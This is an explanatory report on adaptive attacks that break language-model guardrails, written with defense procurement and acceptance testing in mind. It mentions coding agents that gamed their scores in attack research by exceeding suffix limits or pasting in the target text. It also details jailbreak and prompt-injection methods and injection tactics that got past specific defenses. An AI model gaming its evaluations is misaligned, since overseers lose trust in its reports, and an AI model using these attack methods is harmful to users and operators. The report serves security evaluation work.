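# Adaptive attacks on the guardrails of language models bought for defense use

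## Guardrails, the attacks on them, and how defense programs accept a system

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Guardrails are the extra training, standing instructions, and input and output filters that developers and operators add to keep a model from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. The US military now gives its staff access to commercial language models, for instance through its GenAI.mil portal, and the guardrails come with the models. Whoever approves such a system needs to know how often its guardrails fail, but published figures can differ enormously.

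MetaSecAlign is a version of the Llama 3.3 model trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. Its developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates an office assistant with access to email, chat and travel bookings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on the same model succeeded in 96% of 80 cases from the same benchmark. Both figures can be right, because the developers used the benchmark's fixed attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues let a program rewrite its attack up to 800 times per case, using the system's responses to guide each revision. They attacked twelve published guardrails in all, including this one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

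### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is input a user writes to get a model to do what its developer or operator meant it to refuse. For example, a school might run a homework tutor on a language model and instruct it to give hints but never answers. If a pupil claims to be a teacher checking the answer key and the model gives him the answers, the pupil is the attacker and the school, whose rule he got around, is the victim. Jailbreaks usually aim at more dangerous content that could harm the public, such as help with building weapons, and in those cases the victims are outsiders.

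In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them against the user's intent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a pile of CVs. One candidate, without touching the recruiter's system, gets the model to approve him for interview by hiding an instruction to do so in his CV. Planted text can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can call tools such as email or file functions, because the text can then lead it to forward private data or delete files.

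People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking, and NCSC has itself defined prompt injection as a user creating input that makes a model behave in unintended ways, which also covers jailbreaks. A buyer therefore has to ask which one a vendor means, because the vendor may have tested a filter only against instructions hidden in emails and never against a determined user. The two attacks also require different access to a military system. A jailbreak requires an account, while an injection requires only a way to get a document, web page or message into the model's input.

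David C explains why planted text works by comparing it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command, so the database engine can never treat the rest as one. A language model has no equivalent separation, because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the candidate's CV all arrive as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole. Developers label the parts, but Willison, writing in 2026 about research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, reports their finding that models cannot reliably tell privileged text from untrusted input. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as fully as programmers fixed SQL injection.

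### Four families of guardrail

Nasr and colleagues sort the guardrails they attacked into four families, by mechanism.

The easiest defense to add is prompting, which means writing better instructions. Around the release of GPT-3.5, developers added short lines to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) to switch a function off, and attackers soon learned to write a line that switched it on again. Later methods are more careful. Two of them defend against injection. Spotlighting marks the text so that the model can tell trusted passages from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it. Robust prompt optimization (RPO) defends against jailbreaks by using an optimization program to find protective wording that blocks a collection of known and machine-generated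 attacks.

Training against known attacks changes the model itself. Developers produce example attacks, some from hand-written recipes and some by optimization, and train the model to respond to them safely. They hope the model will learn something general about attacks and so resist ones it was not trained on. Circuit Breakers applies this idea to jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign apply it to prompt injections.

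A filter model is a separate model that runs before or after the main one and classifies text as safe or unsafe. When it flags something, the system returns a stock refusal. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all versions of BERT, a small and fairly old language model, trained further on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. Google sells a proprietary filter called Model Armor. Filters appeal to buyers because they can be added to any model without retraining it.

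Guardrails raise false alarms, which lower utility, the share of legitimate tasks that a system completes with its guardrails on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks with no guardrail and 39% with Protect AI's detector. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, so an attack success rate means little without the utility figure.

The last family relies on a check whose details the attacker supposedly does not know. Before the main model handles a document, Data Sentinel, for example, tells a detector model to repeat a secret key once and ignore the text that follows, which is the document. If the detector returns the key, the document has not hijacked it, and the system treats the document as safe. If the key is missing, the system flags the document.

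MELON protects agents by running them twice. The first run is normal, and MELON records every tool call. For the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one, to summarize what the tools returned the first time. Writing a summary doesn't require sending an email, so if the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the tool output, and MELON raises the alarm.

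Operators can combine these measures. The four families do not include designs that restrict what an agent can do regardless of the text the model generates.

### What a success rate counts

A static test runs the same set of known attack texts against every defense. It takes few resources to run, anyone can repeat it, and a guardrail trained on similar texts will do well on it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses feedback from the specific guardrail under test to design or optimize the attack against it.

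An attack success rate can be per attempt, meaning the share of submissions that reach the attacker's goal, or per scenario, meaning the share of situations in which the attacker reaches it at least once. Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition in which people attacked targets that included OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini behind prompt sandwiching. At the model's medium reasoning setting, 0.2% of submissions succeeded. That looks very good per attempt, but it counts as a failure per scenario because somebody did make the agent carry out the planted task.

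The query budget, the number of times an attacker may submit input, links the two. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.2%, 500 attempts give a 63% chance and 1,500 give 95%. Real attempts are not independent. A stock text that fails once will probably fail again on the same case, while an attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often than the formula gives.

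Evaluations therefore have to report the attacker's query budget alongside the success rate. When Nasr and colleagues ran their search program against MetaSecAlign, its success rate was 96%, and the median number of queries to the first success was 37. They would have reported a rate of roughly 48% if they had stopped at 37 queries. An operator can also try to reduce the number of queries an attacker gets. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack, and he advises logging failed tool calls to notice the early attempts.

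### What the attacker sees and knows

A test also needs a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, know and can reach, and how much effort is available to them. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full internals ("white-box" access) has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. An attacker with output scores sees the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, but not its parameters. An attacker with text-only access sees only the reply, as an ordinary customer does.

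Test set-ups do not always match a single level. In the automated attacks on filter models, Nasr and colleagues fed the filter's confidence score back to the attacking program, information that most outsiders would not get from a live product.

Security engineers follow a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs set down in 1883 for military ciphers. A system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. Designs leak, and an adversary can often buy the same product and study it. With no information about the MELON defense, the search program succeeded against it in 76% of scenarios on the Llama 3.3 model. When Nasr and colleagues gave the program the details in the MELON paper, it produced injections that do not activate when the task is a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

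Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they don't consider a guardrail secure in any strong sense if a day of computing on a cluster of processors can break it. Many real attackers know little and are in a hurry, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters stop some of them. That matters less to a defense ministry than to most buyers, because its likely adversaries include foreign intelligence services.

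Researchers had already seen this happen with image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many teams published defenses. The problem was narrowly defined, since the attacker could typically shift each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and success meant a wrong label. Even so, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, Athalye and colleagues broke further defenses in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues did the same in 2020, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks. The most effective defense was to generate new attacks during training and train the classifier on them, but it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, even this toy problem remains largely unsolved.

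Rando and colleagues argue that language models are worse on nearly every count. An attacker can type anything. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, and testers commonly use another language model to make that judgment, which an attack may also fool. Vendors update hosted models without announcing it, so a tester may not know which version a result describes. Rando and colleagues also report dissenting views. Some researchers think jailbreaks are conceptually the easier problem, since the model has to avoid one behavior in every context, whereas a classifier has to get every label right. Others hold that layered defenses may be good enough if they make a successful attack unlikely. That could well be correct for some uses, but it makes the case for a defense depend entirely on the measured rate at which attacks succeed.

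### Acceptance, operational testing and authorization

Acceptance is a term from contract law. The *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (the rulebook for US government purchasing), defines it as the act by which an authorized government representative takes ownership of delivered goods or approves services as performance of the contract. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) requires defense contracting officers to use the rewritten rules on quality starting February 1, 2026.

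The older codified section, *46.501 General*, describes acceptance as the government's acknowledgment that what it received conforms to the contract's quality requirements. If a contract requires only a low attack success rate on a named static test, a system that achieves that rate conforms, even if it would do badly against an adaptive attacker.

A hosted language model that a vendor also sells to companies would ordinarily count as a commercial service. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, the government "must rely on the contractor" for all the inspection and testing needed before the contractor offers such a service for acceptance. The government can still run its own tests after that, because the same rules call for government quality assurance before acceptance and forbid any contract that would bar the government from inspecting.

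Operational testing checks whether representative users can accomplish their mission with the system in the environment where they will use it, according to AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)*, a page on a private reference site. In its manual on testing AI-enabled systems, DoD (2024) tells test organizations to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's. It also requires test plans to contain model cards, short documents that give a model's benchmark results and limitations. DoD further requires a separate set of test data that the developers never see, along with tests of attempts to deceive the system. But the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature. A secret set of attack texts is useful against a developer who trains to the test, but it is still a static test if nobody adapts the texts to the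 guardrail.

An authorization to operate is a security decision in which a senior official reviews evidence about a system's security controls and formally accepts the remaining risk of running it on a government network. That evidence can include a vendor's test report, so a figure like MetaSecAlign's 2% could pass from a developer's paper to a model card, then to an evaluator's plan and the authorizing official, without anyone having run an adaptive attack. David C warns buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims that it can "stop" prompt injection.

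A contract may also contain usage limits, which are rules on what the customer may use the model for. For example, a vendor might forbid customers to track named individuals with its model. The vendor can enforce such a rule by complaining, suspending the account or going to court, but the rule does not bind a foreign agent who plants instructions in a document, because the agent is not a party to the contract. Usage limits and guardrails overlap when a developer trains a model to refuse what its policy forbids, though policies can be too vague to define clearly what the model should refuse. Rando and colleagues cite the idea, which they trace to OpenAI's usage policies, that a model should not produce output that can "harm others". A vendor can waive a usage limit for a military customer but keep the matching guardrail, so that the model still refuses work the contract allows. It can also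 keep a usage limit without having a guardrail that enforces it. Attack success rates are therefore evidence about guardrails, not usage limits.

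## How an automated adaptive attack works

Most published adaptive attacks run the same loop, though they look very different from one another. As Nasr and colleagues describe it, a program proposes candidate attack texts, scores them by submitting them to the guarded system, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes new ones. It repeats these steps until an attack works or it reaches its query limit.

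Versions of the attack differ in what they change on each pass and in how they measure progress. A program can detect tiny improvements if it has access to the model's output probabilities, but if it has only the replies, it needs another measure, and much of the recent research is about finding one.

### Random search and gradients

The simplest automated adaptive attack is random search. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used it on models whose output probabilities they could read. They wrote a prompt template by hand, inserted a harmful request and added a suffix of 25 tokens. In each iteration, a program changed a few neighboring tokens at a random place in the suffix. It kept the change if the model became more likely to open its answer with a chosen word, such as "Sure", because a model that opens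 by agreeing tends to comply. Otherwise, it undid the change.

The program maximizes the log-probability of the word "Sure", which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. This number changes long before the model's behavior does. If a change raises the probability of "Sure" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model will still refuse practically every time, but the program can measure the improvement.

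Because the program accepts only improvements, it can get stuck on a suffix that no small change makes better, even if a very different suffix would work. Restarting from a new random suffix gives it another chance. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 iterations and 10 restarts, although one was usually enough. For Meta's Llama models, a good starting point mattered more. The program can start its search on a hard request with a suffix that already worked on an easy one, which they call self-transfer. Against Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 harmful requests. With random search it succeeded on half, and with self-transfer on all 50.

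An attacker who has the model's parameters should be able to do better than guess. The program fixes a target text t₁ … tₙ that it wants the model to produce and computes a loss,

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | input, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

which falls as the target becomes more likely. The gradient of the loss gives the effect of nudging each part of the input slightly. This works well on images, since a pixel can become slightly brighter. But a token is one item from a fixed vocabulary, and the gradient usually points somewhere between the items. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. It then runs the model on a batch of candidates and keeps the replacement that lowers the loss most.

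Gradient attacks are slow. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to optimize a suffix of only 20 tokens. Gradient attacks are also unreliable, because a small change in wording can shift a model's behavior a lot, in ways the gradient does not predict. The researchers used a gradient attack on only one of the twelve guardrails they tested, RPO, and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

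### Reinforcement learning

Those methods use a language model to write the candidates in ordinary prose. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker model is also trained on the results so that it writes better attacks over time.

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took a closed-source base model with no safety training and gave it the methodology section of the paper describing the guardrail under attack. In each round, the model submitted a candidate attack, received the system's response and a score, analyzed both and wrote a new candidate. A session lasted five rounds, and its result was the best score. They ran 32 independent sessions for each sample, such as one harmful request, for a total of 160 submissions per sample.

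The program then updates the attacker model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, give the central formula. Each attempt i in a group gets an "advantage",

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

where Rᵢ is its score. Suppose four attempts score 2, 2, 2 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.7, so the last attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The update makes text like the last attempt more likely and text like the others less likely. It also limits how far the model can move in one step, so that a single lucky attempt doesn't distort it.

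The attack depends on the score it uses, and Nasr and colleagues built different scores for different guardrails. They relied mainly on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a given text (lower means more likely). For RPO and Circuit Breakers, they combined the perplexity of the harmful target text with a rating from a classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful. For StruQ, they used only the perplexity of the phrase that the attacker wanted the model to print. An attack on Data Sentinel has to redirect the main model and still leave the detector model able to repeat its secret key, so they added the perplexity of the target text in the main model to 1.5 times the perplexity of the key in the detector.

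Training also progressed differently depending on the guardrail. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker model began with simple prompts that all failed, so its scores stayed uniformly low. Midway through training it found a few prompts that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of how Data Sentinel works. A tester who had stopped before then would have reported that the guardrail was robust. Against other guardrails, the scores rose gradually.

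Perplexity scores require access to output probabilities, so these runs say more about a well-informed attacker than about an outsider with an ordinary account.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search improves a pool of candidate texts without changing the attacker model's parameters. Nasr and colleagues based their search on OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving text and code.

A controller stored past candidates in several separate pools and sorted the best ones into a grid by length and diversity. It kept only one candidate in each cell so that near-copies of an early success didn't crowd out everything else. At each step, the controller passed some of the best candidates and some random ones, with their scores and feedback, to a "mutator". This was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions describing the attacker's goal, and it wrote eight new candidates at a time. The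 program submitted these to the guarded system, and a separate language model, the critic, scored each response from 1 to 10.

Each scenario had a budget of 800 queries, though most runs leveled off after 100 to 200. Results varied considerably between runs, so several fresh runs should find more successful attacks than one long run, just as restarts help random search. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much. They found theirs better in a few cases than a simpler one with a single pool, and they did not tune its settings.

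The table below shows a made-up run, much shorter than a real one. A user has asked an office assistant to summarize a shared document. The attacker controls one paragraph of the document and wants the assistant to forward a private file.

| Round | Candidate | What the assistant does | Critic's score | File forwarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: a blunt order | Ignores it | 1 | No |
| 1 | B: a supposed office rule | Mentions the rule in the summary | 3 | No |
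| 2 | C: B, tied to the user's request | Opens the file, then stops | 6 | No |
| 2 | D: B, made more urgent | Warns the user | 2 | No |
| 3 | E: C, with a reason for continuing | Asks the user whether to forward the file | 8 | No |
| 3 | F: C, shortened | Opens the file, then stops | 6 | No |
| 4 | G: E, revised so that no question seems needed | Forwards the file | 10 | Yes |

After round 1, the controller selects B because B scored 3 and A scored 1. The mutator receives B and a record of what the assistant did, then writes C and D. The controller then bases round 3 on C and round 4 on E. The attack succeeds on the seventh query, which is a success rate of one in seven when counted by attempt and a guardrail failure when counted by scenario.

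### Why a yes-or-no score starves the search

The last column of the table has six identical entries before the success. If the program had only that column, A and B would tie in round 1, and the program would be as likely to build on the blunt order as on the office rule. Nasr and colleagues likewise say that a binary score gives their search no way to measure progress and essentially turns it into random guessing, so they added the critic.

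In reinforcement learning the problem shows up in the formula for the advantage. If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, work out how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

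With 32 attempts per group, about 97% of groups are useful for training if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, but only about 3% are if the chance is 0.1%.

Failed attempts give an attacker less to learn from in prompt injection than in jailbreaking. As Chen and colleagues explain, a jailbreaking attack can give a prompt a higher score for any increase in the probability that the target model opens its reply agreeably. An injection usually has to produce a particular tool call with the right details, such as an email to one exact address, and a more agreeable model is not necessarily closer to making that call. Chen and colleagues therefore use a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each new candidate is more likely to succeed than the best one so far. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes part of the candidate's score, so the attacker model can learn even from a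 long run of failures, provided that the judge's guesses are reasonably good.

Yin and colleagues instead trained the attacker model on a series of increasingly robust targets, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. An attacker trained only against the weaker GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra, so it had almost no successes to learn from when training against Terra began. After that training, it reached its goal within ten attempts in only 1.6% of test cases. When the researchers added a training stage against GPT-5.6 Luna, a model of intermediate robustness, 1.9% of attempts on Terra succeeded before any training against Terra. Those successes were enough to learn from, and training against Terra raised the share of test cases broken within ten attempts to 45%.

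The attacker model has to train against its targets in the right order. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut success against Luna from 87.5% of test cases to 1.4%. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini had learned to cancel the user's task with loud commands, which stronger models reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's task and presented the planted task as a required first step.

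Two established reinforcement-learning attacks scored 0% against both Luna and Terra in the same experiments, so a 0% score from an automated attack may mean only that the attack never got started. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that a program can succeed against a commercial filter even with only yes-or-no feedback. That attack took months to develop, cost about $330 and used about 660,000 queries, many of which were flagged.

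### Attacks that game their own score

A richer score helps the search but can also mislead it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, they let the attacker model choose both the phrase that the target should print and the text around it. The attacker model soon found that repeating a string many times made the target likely to echo it, because language models tend to continue repetition. This raised the score without revealing anything about the guardrail, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring.

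Automated judges also make mistakes when nothing is optimizing against them. Andriushchenko and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether a jailbreak had worked. They inspected the outputs and found that around 20% of the successes GPT-4 reported against Claude 2.1 were false.

More capable attackers find more loopholes. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to invent better gradient attacks and scored each attack by how far it lowered the loss on a set of target texts. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit and searched for lucky random seeds. Another, running on GPT-5.5, found within eight attempts that it could paste the target text into the starting input. The researchers excluded that version from their main comparison. They also tested every algorithm on targets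 the agents had never had access to, where the first agent's tricks did not help.

When an attack program games its score, the guardrail usually looks worse than it is, because some of the recorded successes are false. Gaming can also hide a real weakness if the program uses up its budget on a loophole in the score. Checking successes by hand removes the false ones but doesn't reveal weaknesses the program missed.

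### Cheaper and more autonomous attacks in 2026

The 2025 attacks took specialist work. Someone had to design a score for each guardrail, and the reinforcement-learning version relied on a base model that had no safety training and that outsiders could not simply download. Researchers have since reduced the computing power and skill required.

Small models can now do the attacking. Chen and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion parameters and a budget of 260 queries for each pair of user task and planted task. It succeeded in 58% of AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for the best fixed template. Its success rate against MetaSecAlign was only 22%, but Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96% on the same model with more queries, a stronger mutator and fuller feedback. A single automated attack's success rate is therefore only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve.

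Yin and colleagues used an attack model with 4 billion parameters, which also worked against targets it had not trained on. After training against Terra, it succeeded in 47% of test cases within ten attempts on GPT-6 Luna, while the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded in none. An attacker can therefore do most of the training on other products, where the eventual victim cannot notice the failed attempts.

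Other systems need fewer queries because they keep notes on earlier attacks. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which runs on ordinary Claude Code sessions. After each batch of attacks, it records what worked and what failed in a library of strategies, then consults the relevant entries the next time. It needs about 10 queries per test case, whereas reinforcement learning often takes tens of thousands of queries in training. Using a library built on other models and tasks, PIMiner succeeded in 53% of 30 AgentDojo cases against GPT-5.1. In *RedDarwin* (2026), coding agents adapted a stock of reusable jailbreak procedures and found an average of 2.6 different ones that worked per goal, also within 10 queries.

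The dollar figures are small, though they measure different things:

- In *AutoRISE* (2026), two runs that developed jailbreak strategies cost $115.85 together and took about 15 hours, with no rented processors and no human labeling. Trying the results on another model cost $1 to $3. More than half of the money went on judging whether attacks had worked.
- In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), generating a successful attack on an agent cost no more than $0.10 on average. That leaves out the work of building the system.

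*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a way to put such costs on a common footing. It estimates the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of harmful requests in some domain, as

price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate.

Testing 200 candidates 50 times each, at one cent per attempt, would cost $100. A sensible attacker would spend less by trying every candidate a few times and running all 50 attempts only on the promising ones.

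Attacks also take less skill now, since agents can do some of the research. Someone with access to such an agent no longer needs to know how to write an optimizer. The agents in *Claudini* started with a library of 33 published attacks and an evaluation script. They proposed new algorithms, wrote the code, ran it and used the results to plan the next version. Their best algorithms made the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign print a planted word in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning. Printing a fixed word is an easier goal than making an agent misuse its tools, and the attack requires access to the model's parameters. The agents mostly recombined published ideas, and they did much worse when they started with GCG alone.

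OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained with about as much computing as some of the company's largest post-training runs. OpenAI trained it by self-play alongside a varied set of defending models. The attacker earned reward for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their own tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios that were outside its training. OpenAI keeps the model internal and uses its attacks to train newer models to resist them.

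Even an efficient attack program with a high success rate can leave some attacks untested, because a program rewarded for success tends to repeat whatever worked before. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *AutoPI* that two of PIMiner's seven strategies supplied about 80% of its stored examples. Their own program instead works through a published catalog of 132 ways to construct an injection, writes a candidate for each and reworks the failures. It needs no training, and they report that it uses 0.6 GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one graphics processor) per attempt, against 2.9 to 14.5 for three rivals once training is included. The test favors the attacker, who knows the user's task and may fail many times without being caught.

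They also cite a result on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash that shows how much a general search can miss. The model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to faking the markers that separate turns in a conversation. The general attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently did not pursue it far enough.

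## What automated attacks did to published defenses

Nasr and colleagues attacked each of the twelve guardrails they tested with the method they thought most likely to break it. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but on different benchmarks. The researchers mostly reused each developer's benchmark, so a guardrail's new figure can be compared with its old one but not with another guardrail's. The figures below come from the 2025 version of the paper, which they later presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

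### Prompting

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching in as few as 1% of scenarios, but the researchers' evolutionary search succeeded in more than 95%. The guardrails contributed little even to the low rates, because those appeared only on models that already resisted the fixed attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attacks' success rate from 30% to 28%, and sandwiching lowered it to 21%.

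Both methods make the user's task more prominent, on the assumption that injections work by distracting the model from it. The search found injections that presented the planted task as part of the user's task, such as a credential check that the assistant had to complete before it could post the user's message. Emphasizing the user's task doesn't help against these injections, because the planted task looks like a step toward completing it.

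RPO is a guardrail that adds machine-optimized protective wording to prevent jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack defeated it on 98% of requests and the gradient attack on 96%. One successful jailbreak asked for the dangerous material as a document in a spy thriller. RPO's protection against known attacks did not carry over to new ones. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without any of the three prompting guardrails.

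### Training on known attacks

The reinforcement-learning attack got past Circuit Breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests. It also succeeded in every case the researchers tried against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. An attack succeeds in the StruQ test if text in the data makes the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. Most of the successful attacks imitated a message from the system's operator. One stated that the software reading the model's answer expected a particular word on the first line.

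MetaSecAlign's jump from 2% to 96% fits the same pattern. In all three cases, training on example attacks did not make the model resist unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's self-play training is meant to avoid this problem.

### Filter models

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Protect AI's detector, 94% against PromptGuard, 90% against Google's Model Armor and 71% against PIGuard.

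Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One that passed Protect AI's detector read like an office notice saying that, under a new company policy, anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to delete a certain temporary file. A filter cannot check whether the company has such a policy, and a filter strict enough to flag this notice would also flag many genuine notices.

### Secret checks

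Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some designed to evade it. Nasr and colleagues tested it with two simple tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and whether it is spam. The attacker had to make the main model do one when the user had asked for the other. The winning attack redefined the task without canceling it, by telling the model to use the text's sentiment as evidence about whether it was spam. The detector model still returned its secret key, so the text passed as safe, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no guardrail.

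The search beat MELON even without information about its design, because some injections happened to take effect in the agent's normal run but not in the summarizing run. Adding that information raised the search's success rate on Llama 3.3 from 76% to 95%.

### The same test with and without guardrails

The AgentDojo results allow some comparison because Nasr and colleagues ran the same attacks on several models with and without guardrails. Both success rates in the table below are per scenario. The static rate is for the benchmark's best-known attack template. The median counts only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

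| Model | Guardrail | Utility | Static success | Search success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
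| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

With no guardrail, GPT-5 Mini had a 0% attack success rate on the static test, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. The static test also gave 0% for every guardrail the researchers added to the model. A vendor could therefore have added a filter that did nothing and truthfully reported that no attack got through on that test.

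With PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed nearly half of the legitimate tasks it could otherwise complete, as many as with Protect AI's detector. PromptGuard barely reduced the model's utility, but it stopped almost no attacks, even on the static test. PIGuard resisted the search best, though it's unclear how well it would resist if its developers tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting guardrails do not make a model more robust. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be chance, since the search's results vary a lot from run to run. The researchers believe the search would also defeat GPT-5 Mini if allowed more queries, but they did not test this.

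They also paired the guardrails with MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, which gives some evidence about layering defenses. With PIGuard, the attacker won in 61% of scenarios on the ordinary Llama 3.3 and 64% on MetaSecAlign, so the second layer didn't reduce the attacker's success. It did raise the median number of queries from 45 to 93, which gives an operator watching for failed attempts more time to notice the attack.

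### Eight guardrails for agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar result some months earlier with a different kind of attack. Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight guardrails on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which planted text tries to make an agent harm its user or send out the user's private data. Their attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every guardrail.

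They assumed an attacker with full internals and adapted gradient attacks to each guardrail. Against a detector, for example, the program looked for a string that minimized

L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect,

where the first loss falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to pass the text. They set α to 0.5, which gives the two goals equal weight. Protect AI's detector, one of the eight, flagged 61% of the original attacks. After the joint optimization it flagged 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

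Another guardrail rejects text with high perplexity, because gradient attacks tend to produce gibberish. It caught 65% of the strings from an ordinary gradient attack. When Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that builds more readable strings from left to right, the detection rate fell to 1%. A third guardrail paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it, which scrambles an optimized string. Zhan's team trained a second string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the first one intact. On the Llama agent, this raised the attack's success rate from 8% to 54%.

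Only 9% of the original, static attacks had succeeded against the Llama agent with no guardrail. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often, even when the agent had a guardrail.

On 16 AgentDojo cases, the adaptive attack's success rate fell below the 50% figure against a language model acting as detector (31%) and against a prompt that warned the agent about planted instructions (44%). Zhan and colleagues suspect that longer inputs make the strings harder to optimize, since the AgentDojo cases averaged 3,823 tokens and the InjecAgent ones 1,033. They tested each guardrail alone and did not measure utility. The attacks need the parameters of both the agent and the detector, so an attacker could not run them directly on a hosted model.

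### Changing only the number of rounds

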